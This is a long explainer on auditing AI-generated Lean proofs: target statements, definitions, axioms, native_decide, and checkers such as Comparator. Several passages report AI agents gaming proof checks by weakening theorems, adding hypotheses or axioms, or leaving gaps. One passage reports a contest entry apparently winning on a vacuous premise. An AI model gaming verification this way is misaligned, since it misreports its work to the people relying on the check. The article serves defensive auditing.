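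If the logic allows generalization over properties, the proof is short enough to check by hand. The proof defines a number as anything that has all the properties just described, and shows by induction that f turns numbers into numbers. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) reports that Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown verified Boolos's short proof in two proof assistants, Omega and Mizar. Lean's logic can also express the lemma this proof needs.

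### How deep Mathlib goes

Logicians designed these extreme examples, so they don't show how much lemmas save in ordinary mathematics. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured these savings in *Compression is all you need*, using the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which had about 464,000 elements, including definitions and theorems.

They gave each of Lean's built-in elements a length of 1. The unfolded length of anything else is the sum of the unfolded lengths of everything it refers to, counting repeated references each time. One of their examples is a lemma that "A and B" implies B. It refers to built-in elements seven times, so its unfolded length is 7. If a theorem cited the lemma three times, those citations would add 21 to the theorem's unfolded length.

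The longest chain of references in Mathlib had about 300 levels. Each level roughly doubled the typical unfolded length, as in the ladder example, but the source text stayed about the same length at every level, with a median of roughly 50 to 120 tokens (words and symbols). The element that is longest when unfolded, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ built-in elements. Another theorem is nine tokens long in the source and unfolds to 2 × 10⁵⁴ built-in elements.

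Computers could not read the unfolded versions either. A machine that had processed a trillion symbols a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10³⁰. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI systems a billion times faster than people could not deal with proofs 10¹⁰⁰ steps long. AI-generated mathematics therefore has to use lemmas and definitions, as human mathematics does.

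The figure of 300 levels depends on how one builds the graph. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a February 2026 snapshot and different extraction tools, and found 308,129 declarations, 8.4 million links between them, and a depth of only 84. The two depths are not comparable, and neither is the depth of mathematics itself. Their finding that 74.2% of the links do not appear in the source code, because Lean inserts them automatically, is more useful to an auditor. It means that reading the source is a poor way to find a theorem's dependencies, but a program can extract the full list.

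Aryal measured only the intermediate claims inside individual proofs. A few Mathlib proofs would become 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger without them. But 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once in their proof, and these save no space. In a sample of 96 projects from OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. So AI-written proofs seem to contain many lemmas that save little space, which matters for attempts to shorten the proofs but not for whether they are correct.

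### Why each lemma needs only one check

A formal system avoids Carroll's regress by treating inference rules as operations to carry out. Suppose one part of a proof establishes "A implies B" and another establishes A. Lean's kernel checks whether the A that the implication requires matches the A that was proved, and if so, it accepts the two parts together as a proof of B. It needs no premise permitting this step. An author could add such a premise as a theorem, which would be Achilles' C, but the kernel would have to carry out the same operation again to use it.

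This would not persuade a Tortoise who doubted the rule, but it limits the doubt to a short, fixed list of rules that people can examine once, instead of a new premise at every step.

The kernel also keeps the record that the research literature lacks. Once it has accepted a lemma, it stores the lemma's name and statement. When a later proof cites the lemma, the kernel checks that the proof meets the lemma's conditions at that point, but normally does not recheck the lemma's own proof. In the ladder example, it would check 31 proofs containing 60 citations.

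Checking a lemma once is enough because its formal statement includes all its conditions, so its proof does not depend on where the lemma is used. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true statements, the first lemma must be true. The second relies only on the axioms and perhaps the first lemma, so it must also be true, and the same reasoning applies to each later lemma and to the final theorem.

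The work therefore grows roughly with the length of the proof as written, not with its unfolded length. That is how a checker could get through the Riemann proof in less than half an hour. Some short steps are still slow, because the kernel may have to calculate through many layers of definitions.

The argument works only if the kernel has checked *every* lemma that the theorem depends on. A single false lemma could produce a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. In the research literature, a false lemma often does limited damage, because the people who cite it are trying to prove things they have other reasons to believe. An AI system searching for any proof that Lean will accept may use the lemma to prove something there is no other reason to believe. So even if the kernel has checked 99.9% of the lemmas, the theorem may still have no proof.

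The Next Web reports that the final proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used 29,500 of the 30,300 intermediate theorems that Claude proved along the way. A gap in one of the other 800 would not have affected the result, because the theorem does not depend on them.

### What an auditor can skip

Once a reliable checker has accepted a proof, an auditor who only wants to know whether the theorem is true does not have to read the proofs of its lemmas, or even their statements.

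The faulty theorem `primes_are_odd` from the first section assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4. If a longer proof used it as a lemma to show that 7 is odd, the kernel would require a proof that 7 equals 4, which is impossible to supply. A lemma that is weaker than its name suggests does no harm, because later proofs can use only what it actually states.

The target statement has no such protection. If `primes_are_odd` is the final theorem, no later step will fail and expose the mistake. The same distinction applies to definitions. An AI system could use a bizarre definition of "prime" inside its proof, and the result would still stand as long as the target statement used the standard one. But if the target statement uses the bizarre definition, the code proves a different theorem from the one people think it proves.

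A human auditor therefore has to read the target statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on down to a library the auditor already trusts. A dependency graph makes this much easier, because the auditor can ignore links that come only from proofs. Li and colleagues found that these make up 43.9% of all links in Mathlib.

How much an auditor must read depends little on the proof's length. The 17-million-line Riemann proof establishes a statement that is already in Mathlib, where experts have examined it. The file with Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, but only about 2% of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Xena describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. An auditor would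 have more to read for that statement alone than for the entire Riemann proof.

Lemmas matter again if the auditor also has to judge a written argument that comes with the code, because the argument may not match the code.

### What remains to be trusted

The chain ends with a few assumptions that the proof itself cannot establish: that the axioms and rules are sound, that the checker follows them, that the computer ran the checker correctly, and that the target statement means what people think it means.

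A computer fault is the least worrying of these, because repeating the check on other machines would almost certainly expose it. A bug in the checker is a more serious concern, because Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers, `con-leche` and `con-ron`, which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. This result covers the rules of Lean's logic as well as the checkers' code, because a contradiction in those rules would allow false proofs.

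That guarantee is a real improvement, but it only moves the end of the chain. A program had to check the proof about the checkers, and a person has to judge whether the statement it proves captures what "cannot accept a false proof" should mean. The guarantee also depends on set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any such guarantee has to assume something beyond the system it covers.

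This last assumption should not trouble an auditor much. Nearly all modern mathematics relies on set theory, so someone who doubts the Riemann proof for that reason has just as much reason to doubt most other published theorems.

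## Checking what was proved: the statement and its definitions

No later step in a formal proof can expose a mistake in the target statement, so a person has to look for mistakes there. The work has five steps:

1. Write the target statement in a separate file that imports only a trusted library.
2. List every definition the statement depends on.
3. Read those definitions.
4. Test them.
5. Have a program confirm that the code proves exactly that statement.

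### Isolating and reading the statement

Here is a suitable file for Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
import Mathlib

theorem target (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

The `sorry` is deliberate, because the file only has to record what the code under audit should prove. The hypotheses `ha`, `hb` and `hc` require a, b and c to be positive, the condition missing from the faulty version in Buzzard's post. Since the file imports nothing from the proof's author, the author's notation and definitions cannot change its meaning. It is best to write the file from the ordinary mathematical statement before looking at the author's formal version, because a missing condition is hard to notice in a statement that otherwise looks right.

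If Mathlib lacks some of the concepts, the file has to define them too. The auditor can write these definitions or copy the author's, but copied definitions need as much scrutiny as the statement.

A program can then list the definitions. It has to start from the elaborated statement, not the source text, and it stops wherever it reaches the trusted library. For the file above, the list is empty because Lean and Mathlib already define everything in it.

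Hypotheses in this list can be easy to miss, because Lean lets an author bundle conditions into a *type class*, which a theorem can then require with a few characters in square brackets. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describe a project called EML, which builds all the functions of a scientific calculator from a single operation. Some of its corollaries require a type class named `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`, and the project supplies nothing that satisfies it. The corollaries are valid, and the project labels them honestly, but if nothing can satisfy the type class, they never apply.

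The auditor reads each definition on the list next to the mathematical definition it should match, and writes down every difference. Authors can make this much easier, as in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), whose constructions and proofs came from AI agents. Its Lean repository lists the formal declaration for each numbered statement and proof step, along with the places where the formal version differs in form from the text. When a formal deduction relies on a comparison from the literature that the project has not formalized, it takes that comparison as an explicit hypothesis. The author also says which parts he or she checked personally, including the main Lean definitions and statements.

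### Three statements that mislead

Lean accepts each of the next three theorems, and each has a short proof. Only the statements appear here.

```
theorem big_result (a : ℕ → ℕ) (h : ∀ n, a (n + 1) < a n) :
    RiemannHypothesis
```

This says that the Riemann hypothesis holds if there is an infinite sequence of natural numbers in which each term is smaller than the one before. No such sequence exists. One that starts at 10, for example, can decrease at most ten times, because it can't go below zero. The theorem is therefore vacuous, like `primes_are_odd`. The assumption is easy to miss because it doesn't look suspicious, and real numbers can satisfy it, as 1, ½, ¼, … does.

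```
theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / (x - 1) = 2 / (x ^ 2 - 1)
```

Solving this equation by hand gives x = 1, but that value makes both sides divide by zero, so the equation has no solution. In Lean, x = 1 is a solution because Lean defines division by zero as zero, so both sides equal 0.

This convention does not make Lean inconsistent. Division in Lean has to return some number for every input, and zero is convenient. Rules that fail at zero, such as x/x = 1, carry the hypothesis that x is not zero. The convention only changes what statements mean. Mathlib also sets log 0 = 0, and the lecture notes show how this affected EML. The expression exp(½ log x) equals √x for every positive x, but at x = 0 Lean evaluates it as exp(0), which is 1, while √0 is 0.

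```
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) : ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4
```

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Suppose a Lean theorem states it this way: for every natural number N, there are two different primes p and q greater than N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. In ordinary arithmetic this would be correct, because p and q would be at most 2 apart. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. For N = 100, the primes p = 101 and q = 997 satisfy the condition because p − q is 0. The proof therefore needs only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Subtracting in the integers, which include negative numbers, fixes the statement.

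### How to test a statement

Different mistakes call for different tests.

| Mistake in the formal statement | Test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|
| It is false | Try simple cases, or try to prove the opposite |
| Its hypotheses contradict each other | Ask for an example that satisfies all of them |
| It is weaker than the intended theorem | Derive a known consequence |
| It is about a different object | Prove it equivalent to another formulation |

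Simple cases are the easiest way to test a definition. If an author writes a new definition of "prime", Lean should be able to prove that 2, 3 and 5 satisfy it and that 0, 1 and 4 do not. Cases like zero, one and the empty set deserve the most attention, because that is where Lean's conventions differ from ordinary usage. For `twin_primes`, a single pair such as 101 and 997 is enough to show that something is wrong.

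An AI system can also try to disprove the statement. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the AI prover Leanstral tries to prove the negation of any property it fails to prove, and DeepSeek-Prover filters out bad statements by attempting disproofs in parallel. This would quickly catch the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros, but not the three theorems above, because they are all true.

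An auditor can check that a theorem's hypotheses can hold together by asking for one object that satisfies all of them and having Lean verify it. Nobody could supply such a sequence for `big_result`. When an example is hard to construct, an AI system can try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone, though failing to find one shows little. A theorem can be worthwhile even when no example is known. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about odd perfect numbers (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) without knowing whether any exist.

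Deriving consequences tests whether a statement is strong enough. The actual twin prime conjecture implies that some pair of primes beyond 100 differs by exactly 2. An attempt to derive this from `twin_primes` alone would fail, because the theorem allows primes that are far apart. The same test works for definitions. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has a known number of elements, about 8 × 10⁵³. An auditor of Axiom's classification theorem could ask for a proof that the group the code calls the Monster has exactly the known number. An error in a long definition would probably change that number.

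Proving equivalence is the most demanding test, because it can catch a statement that is too strong as well as one that is too weak. Mathlib has its own definition, `FermatLastTheorem`, which requires a, b and c to be nonzero rather than positive. For natural numbers these conditions mean the same thing, and a short proof can connect the two versions. The second formulation should come from somebody else, because an AI system that writes both may make the same mistake twice.

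### Matching the proof to the statement

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, handles the last step. It checks that the theorem's statement and the definitions the statement depends on are the same in the author's code as in the auditor's file.

People who let AI agents write proofs often fix the statement in advance. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* warns that agents able to edit proof files may game the checker by weakening the theorem, leaving a `sorry` or adding an axiom. The paper's prover cannot edit the statement, and Comparator examines the result. Software verification uses a *specification*, a precise description of what a program should do, in the same role as the target statement in mathematics. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a similar system with separate automatic checks that reject weakened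 specifications and invented axioms.

An agent that changes a statement may have found a real problem with it. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a programming languages researcher describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 to formalize a paper about rounding numbers. The researcher checked the output and noticed that the agent had added hypotheses to some theorems. When the researcher told it to remove them, the agent worked for a while, gave up, and eventually produced a counterexample. The paper's definition of "rounding to odd" had left some cases open. The researcher fixed the definition, and the agent found another counterexample, which showed that the paper's theorem did need an additional hypothesis, though a weaker one than the agent had first added.

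So the added hypotheses were partly a shortcut and partly a sign that the original theorems were wrong. Freezing the statements would have stopped the agent from adding them, but it would not have shown why the proof kept failing. The researcher concluded that users have to judge definitions and theorem statements themselves.

### When the agreed statement has a hole

Comparison doesn't help if the statement everyone agreed on is faulty. In July 2026 the security firm zkSecurity opened a contest to design efficient circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing private data. A circuit here is a system of equations that encodes the calculation, and one with fewer equations takes less computation. Contestants could leave the design to AI systems, but every entry needed a Lean proof that the circuit was correct, and the organizers checked these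 proofs with Comparator.

zkSecurity's *zk.golf* explains that an entry had to prove two things. *Soundness* means that the circuit never accepts a false claim, and *completeness* means that it can accept the true ones. The organizers knew that soundness alone would reward a useless circuit. The equation 1 = 0 has no solution, so a circuit consisting of that equation accepts nothing and is therefore perfectly sound. It is also about as cheap as a circuit can be. The completeness requirement rules it out.

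QED Audit reportedly reached the top of the leaderboard anyway. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits* says it appears to have done so by making a premise false, but adds that this may not be exactly right. The explanation is plausible because soundness and completeness both have the form "if the assumptions hold, then …", so if the assumptions can never hold, both are true of any circuit, however useless. If that is what happened, the Lean proof was valid and the flaw was in the organizers' statement. Asking every entrant for one input that satisfied the assumptions would probably have fixed it.

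Specifications written by experts can be wrong too. libcrux is a cryptographic library with formally verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in a public dispute with the developers, says it found two bugs in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The developers had said nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both claims could be true, since code can match a faulty specification.

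### OpenAI's Yang–Mills result

The most contested statement of 2026 is that of the Yang–Mills problem, and the dispute is over the word "exists". The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. As Douglas (2004) states it in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, the problem is to prove that, for every symmetry group of a certain kind, the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory in four-dimensional space exists and has a *mass gap*. A mass gap means that the theory's particles cannot be arbitrarily light.

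On 26 October OpenAI announced a rigorous proof of existence. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Peter Woit of Columbia University complained that the company had not said exactly what "existence" meant. OpenAI had given the proof to five physicists led by David Gross, including Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem's official description with Edward Witten.

The five said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and judged that it settled the existence part. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written argument. Witten, who was not among the five, called the proof a "very important milestone".

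Woit replied that the official description explicitly excludes this kind of existence. Mathematicians usually try to construct such a theory from approximations, for example by replacing space with a grid and then making the grid finer and larger. A *compactness* argument shows that some selection of these approximations converges to a limit, but establishes little about the limit's properties. For example, taking every second term of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … gives a convergent sequence, but its limit is 0 or 1 depending on where you start. According to Woit, such an argument meets the official description only if other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory. He says OpenAI has not established the mass gap or anything comparable.

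According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI acknowledges in the accompanying paper that the work proves neither a mass gap nor the uniqueness of the limit as the volume becomes infinite.

The physicists and Woit disagree more about what to call the theorem than about the Lean code. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the assessments as mainly a check that the Lean code matches the prose claims. This check is useful, but it cannot show that the claims answer the prize problem. To check that, an auditor would have to list the properties that the formal statement guarantees for the limit and compare them with the official description. Woit is right if the statement guarantees little more than the limit's existence. If it also guarantees the standard axioms, the physicists have a reasonable case, although Woit could still point to the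 missing mass gap.

In its wider announcement, OpenAI also claimed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit's objection to this claim seems strong. He points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why particles have mass.

Even the phrase "the standard axioms" can be ambiguous. Woit's *Formalization of QFT?* discusses two systems of axioms for quantum field theory that correspond to each other but are not the same. A theory can also satisfy axioms without being interesting. According to the documentation of a Lean project on a simpler quantum field theory, listed on the package index Reservoir, the project's main existence theorem used to have a "δ₀-vacuity loophole". In standard notation, δ₀ describes a field that is always zero. The project has since closed the loophole, and it proves separately,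 in one setting, that the theory involves real interactions.

A clean list of axioms doesn't show that a theorem's statement and definitions mean what they appear to mean. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, asked Lean users for feedback on a 9,250-line proof of Yang–Mills existence and the mass gap that used no `sorry` and, by his account, no added axioms. The theorem is that there exist a `HilbertSpace`, a `GaugeField` and a number for which, among other things, `is_pure_su3_ym` holds. These names sound right, but an auditor would have to look up how the project defines each one before giving the theorem any weight.

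### OpenAI's manuscripts and how often statements are wrong

OpenAI's release of 6 October raised the same questions on a larger scale. Its 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. That left 719, the number Mehta and some others use.

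OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* says the changes affected proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Neither report identifies a formal statement that turned out to be wrong. The errors they describe are in the written papers, and only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in or near his field and found one that Lean had verified.

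The revised statements and hypotheses still matter for formal proofs. If a paper's theorem is missing a hypothesis, a faithful translation will be missing it too. Lean will then correctly reject every proof, and the AI system will be under pressure to change the statement until Lean accepts one, as happened with the paper on rounding.

It is hard to say how often formal statements are wrong in general. Two counts from 2026 give some idea, but they measure different things. The mismatches Buzzard reported in OpenAI's release come to about 13% of the theorems with Lean code, though in those cases the code may still correctly state something else in the paper. In the rounding project, after half a working day, three of eight theorems differed from the paper. One was slightly modified, and two had extra hypotheses. This is a single small project, and some of the differences were necessary because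 the paper was wrong.

Neither figure is a reliable misformalization rate. To measure one properly, experts would have to compare a large sample of formal statements with the originals. The result would depend on the sample, since a school problem is much easier to translate than a definition in algebraic geometry. The lecture notes mention ProofNet, a benchmark that measures whether translations are faithful, not just whether they compile.

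Automatic translation is done at such a large scale that even a low error rate can produce many wrong statements. According to the lecture notes, Goedel-Prover's developers formalized 1.64 million statements to train it. A 1% error rate would make 16,400 of them wrong. An AI system may still learn plenty from a training set with that many errors, but an auditor usually has one statement to check, and an average error rate does little to show whether that statement is right.

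### Why the work follows the size of the statement

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean it takes one line:

```
∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

Someone who knows Mathlib could check this in a few minutes, however long the proof was.

Perfectoid spaces, geometric objects introduced by Peter Scholze, are at the other extreme. Buzzard, Patrick Massot and Johan Commelin defined them in Lean without proving any major theorem about them. The journalist Kevin Hartnett reported in 2020 that the definition combined more than 3,000 other definitions, with 30,000 connections between them. Any theorem that begins "let X be a perfectoid space" depends on all those definitions, even if its proof is only a line long.

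Readers only have to read the new ones each time, not all 3,000. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) makes this point about protocols that keep networks of computers in agreement. Researchers still have to check by hand that a formal specification describes the intended protocol, but after checking the definitions that all such protocols share, they can concentrate on the parts specific to the new one.

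Axiom wants its formalization of the Stacks Project to serve as this kind of foundation for algebraic geometry. It has 16 million lines of Lean, roughly 2,100 for each page of text. Unlike a proof of a single theorem, the library has no one target statement. Someone who cites a theorem from it needs to check only that theorem and the definitions it depends on, but trusting the whole library requires checking all its definitions. A mistake in a basic definition would affect every later statement that uses it.

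The project's size also tests its definitions. Mathematicians already know what should be true of the objects in the Stacks Project, and a wrong definition would probably make some known theorem impossible to prove. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that definitions should "not fight with each other". This evidence is good only if the formal theorems mean the same as the originals. AI agents wrote the formal theorems too, and could have adjusted one to fit a bad definition.

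The formal verification of Signal shows the difference between proof and specification in software. Signal's protocol encrypts messages in several apps, including WhatsApp. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved security properties of the compiled code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that 1.2 million lines of Lean covered the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million verified the program's individual instructions. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof depends on some 26,000 lines that people have to trust, about one in 250, which contain the specifications and a description of how the machine works.

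ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says that human experts reviewed every specification, and that AI agents then audited the proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. If "codebase" means the Lean code, that is around 65,000 lines. The agents picked code that seemed to need attention rather than a random sample, so their selection does not show that they would have noticed every questionable definition in the rest.

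The DeepMind researchers also tested their specifications by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. Both times the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is a good test for any specification, because one that was too weak would have allowed the bugs. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and both were already known.

The verification assumes that the low-level cryptographic components behave as specified, and it does not cover the whole app. Tom's Hardware points out that the verification probably would not catch extra code that copied a user's messages. The researchers said that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

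## Checking that it was proved: rebuilding, axioms and independent checkers

Once an auditor has a target statement they trust, machines can do most of the checking that the author's code proves it. The procedure has seven steps.

| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the code in isolation | Code that doesn't compile, or compiles only with the author's own files |
| 2. Search for `sorry` and similar commands | Gaps that the author left in |
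| 3. List the axioms | Gaps in any lemma behind the theorem, and unproved assumptions |
| 4. Export the finished proof | Nothing by itself, but the later steps can then avoid running the author's code |
| 5. Replay the proof in Lean's kernel | Theorems that entered the project without a check |
| 6. Run independent checkers | Bugs in Lean's kernel |
| 7. Compare with the target statement | A valid proof of something else |

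### The de Bruijn criterion

The procedure depends on the *de Bruijn criterion*, which a proof assistant meets if it produces proofs that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started Automath, one of the first systems for checking mathematics by computer, in the late 1960s. Lean is designed to meet this criterion. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in its logical language.

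In his 1998 essay "How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof", Robert Pollack imagines that someone hands you a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had at the time. The proof would be far too long to read like one in a journal, so Pollack suggests reading two short things instead. The first is a checker simple enough to understand, which you then run on the proof. The second is the formal statement, which you compare with what you know as Fermat's Last Theorem.

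Pollack thought this was close to, but not quite the same as, the experience of believing an ordinary proof. You also have to believe that a physical computer worked correctly, which you don't need to do when you follow an argument in your head.

A proof assistant can meet the de Bruijn criterion without anyone running a separate checker. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, May 2026) argues that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof. This is true if the kernel has no bugs and nothing interferes with it, but neither condition held in the summer of 2026.

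### Rebuilding and searching for gaps

Tactics are programs that run while Lean compiles a project. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's code without protection can compromise the auditor's machine, and that no later check on that machine can then be trusted. The auditor should therefore build the project in a container or virtual machine that has no network access and holds nothing valuable.

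The build should also start from the source. Lean stores compiled code in files ending in `.olean`, and if the author supplies these, the auditor's machine may use them and never compile the source. The safest approach is to delete them and download Mathlib from its official repository, at the exact version specified in the project, because a copy from elsewhere could contain altered definitions.

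The audit can't begin until the proof builds. A failed build is not evidence that the theorem is false, because the cause may be the wrong version of Lean or too little memory, as in Buzzard's first attempt to build the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The next step is to look for holes. This example has one:

```
import Mathlib

theorem hard_step : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
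  sorry

theorem goldbach_100 : ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 100 :=
  hard_step 100 (by norm_num) (by decide)

#print axioms goldbach_100
```

The first theorem is Goldbach's conjecture with no proof. The second, `goldbach_100`, applies it to 100. The missing proof is in the first theorem, so Lean still puts two blue check marks next to `goldbach_100` in the editor, which mean that the kernel has accepted it. `goldbach_100` is true, since 3 + 97 = 100, but this file doesn't prove it.

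A text search for `sorry` finds the hole immediately. On a large project, it also turns up comments and abandoned files, and it can miss a command the author has defined to do the same thing under another name, so it is better as a guide to the code than as a test. Other terms worth searching for include `axiom`, `native_decide` and `debug.skipKernelTC`. The last switches off the kernel's check, and there is no honest reason to use it in a finished proof.

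### Listing the axioms

The command `#print axioms` in the last line of the example is the real test for holes, because it also covers the lemmas behind the theorem. Here it prints a list that includes `sorryAx`. For a finished proof, the list should contain nothing except the three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: if you group objects together by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.
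- `Classical.choice`: if a collection has at least one member, you can pick one, even with no rule for choosing it.

Most of Mathlib relies on these axioms, which allow mathematicians' ordinary reasoning, including proof by contradiction. Lean's documentation counts seven axioms as standard, so the word "standard" can mislead, and it is best to compare the axioms by name.

Any other name on the list is an assumption the author added. Rute (2025) pointed out on Lean's discussion forum that people do use axioms for good reasons, and that some problems in the benchmark CombiBench contain them. A theorem that uses an added axiom is conditional on it, so the auditor has to judge the axiom as carefully as the theorem's statement.

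### Why `native_decide` enlarges the trusted base

One kind of extra axiom deserves its own discussion, because authors can add it without meaning to assume anything. Some statements can be settled by calculation:

```
theorem big_prime : Nat.Prime 1000003 := by native_decide
```

With the ordinary tactic `decide`, the kernel does the calculation itself, one logical step at a time, which can be very slow. If a proof uses `native_decide` instead, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom, so the kernel never checks the calculation.

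The trusted base therefore has to include Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and every place where a library makes the compiler replace a function with a faster version. Suppose a library defines a function to be 0 for every input, but the fast version mistakenly returns 1 when the input is 7. Then the function can be proved to give 0 at 7 from its definition, using only the kernel, and to give 1 at 7 using `native_decide`. Together these results prove 0 = 1, from which any statement follows.

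Lean versions up to 4.28 recorded all calculations done by native evaluation under one axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29, each calculation has had its own axiom, which makes it easier to see which calculations a reader has to trust. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation as generally trustworthy when a well-tested tactic uses it in a fixed way, but warns that general use can create invalid proofs.

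The best policy for an unreviewed AI-generated proof is to reject native evaluation. Independent checkers can't check proofs that use it, because they don't have Lean's compiler. The author can often replace the calculation with one that the kernel can handle. If not, the auditor can repeat the calculation with unrelated software and report the result as an extra assumption. Checking that 1,000,003 is prime this way takes a moment.

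### Exporting and replaying the proof

The first three steps share a weakness. Lean runs the author's code, and the auditor then relies on the same running copy of Lean to report what happened. Rute wanted a checking tool that did not rely on `#print axioms`, because the command is part of the user interface and may have bugs of its own.

A program called `lean4checker` partly fixes this. It reads the compiled `.olean` files and rechecks every stored proof with the kernel. This catches code that added a theorem without having the kernel check it, and also some accidental bugs, for example in how Lean keeps track of proofs that it checks in parallel. The auditor should run it with the option `--fresh`, since otherwise it can accept some files without rechecking them. But `lean4checker` assumes that the compiled files are well formed, so an attacker could target it with a deliberately malformed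 one.

A proof export removes more of this risk, because a checker can read it without running any of the author's code. The auditor can copy the export out of the container and check it on a clean machine.

A bug fixed in Lean 4.32.1 shows why it matters to check a proof in a separate process from the one that built it. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Exporting the proof and checking it in another process avoided the problem.

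The security firm Trail of Bits found the other fault, in Lean's handling of text. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical short proof of the theorem with the blue check marks beside it. The firm stresses that this was not a kernel soundness bug. Because the screen can be wrong even when the kernel is correct, a screenshot of check marks is very weak evidence in an audit.

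### What SafeVerify and comparator do

SafeVerify and comparator combine several of these steps. Both start from two files, the auditor's statement and the author's proof.

SafeVerify is a community tool that compares the auditor's compiled file with the author's. It checks that each theorem in the auditor's file appears in the author's with the same name and statement, rejects axioms outside the standard three, and replays the author's proofs through Lean's kernel. It was designed for AI-generated submissions, where a proof may come with code that tampers with Lean. But it relies on the compiled files and on a single kernel.

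Comparator separates the stages more strictly. It builds the author's code in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, where the author's code can't reach, it checks the export's format, compares the statements and replays the proof with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both. The Lean Language Reference calls this the "gold standard" and recommends it for prize competitions and for "unaligned AI" (AI systems that may not share their users' aims).

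Comparator still relies on the auditor's statement and on the soundness of Lean's logic. According to the official guidance, comparator itself must also work correctly, its sandbox must be secure, and there must be no bug that affects all the checkers.

A report that a proof "passed comparator" should give the Lean version and the checkers used. According to Axiom Math's *comparator*, the company's hosted version supports only Lean 4.21.0 and ignores requests for any other. Lean 4.21.0 is older than every kernel fix made in the summer of 2026.

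### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century.

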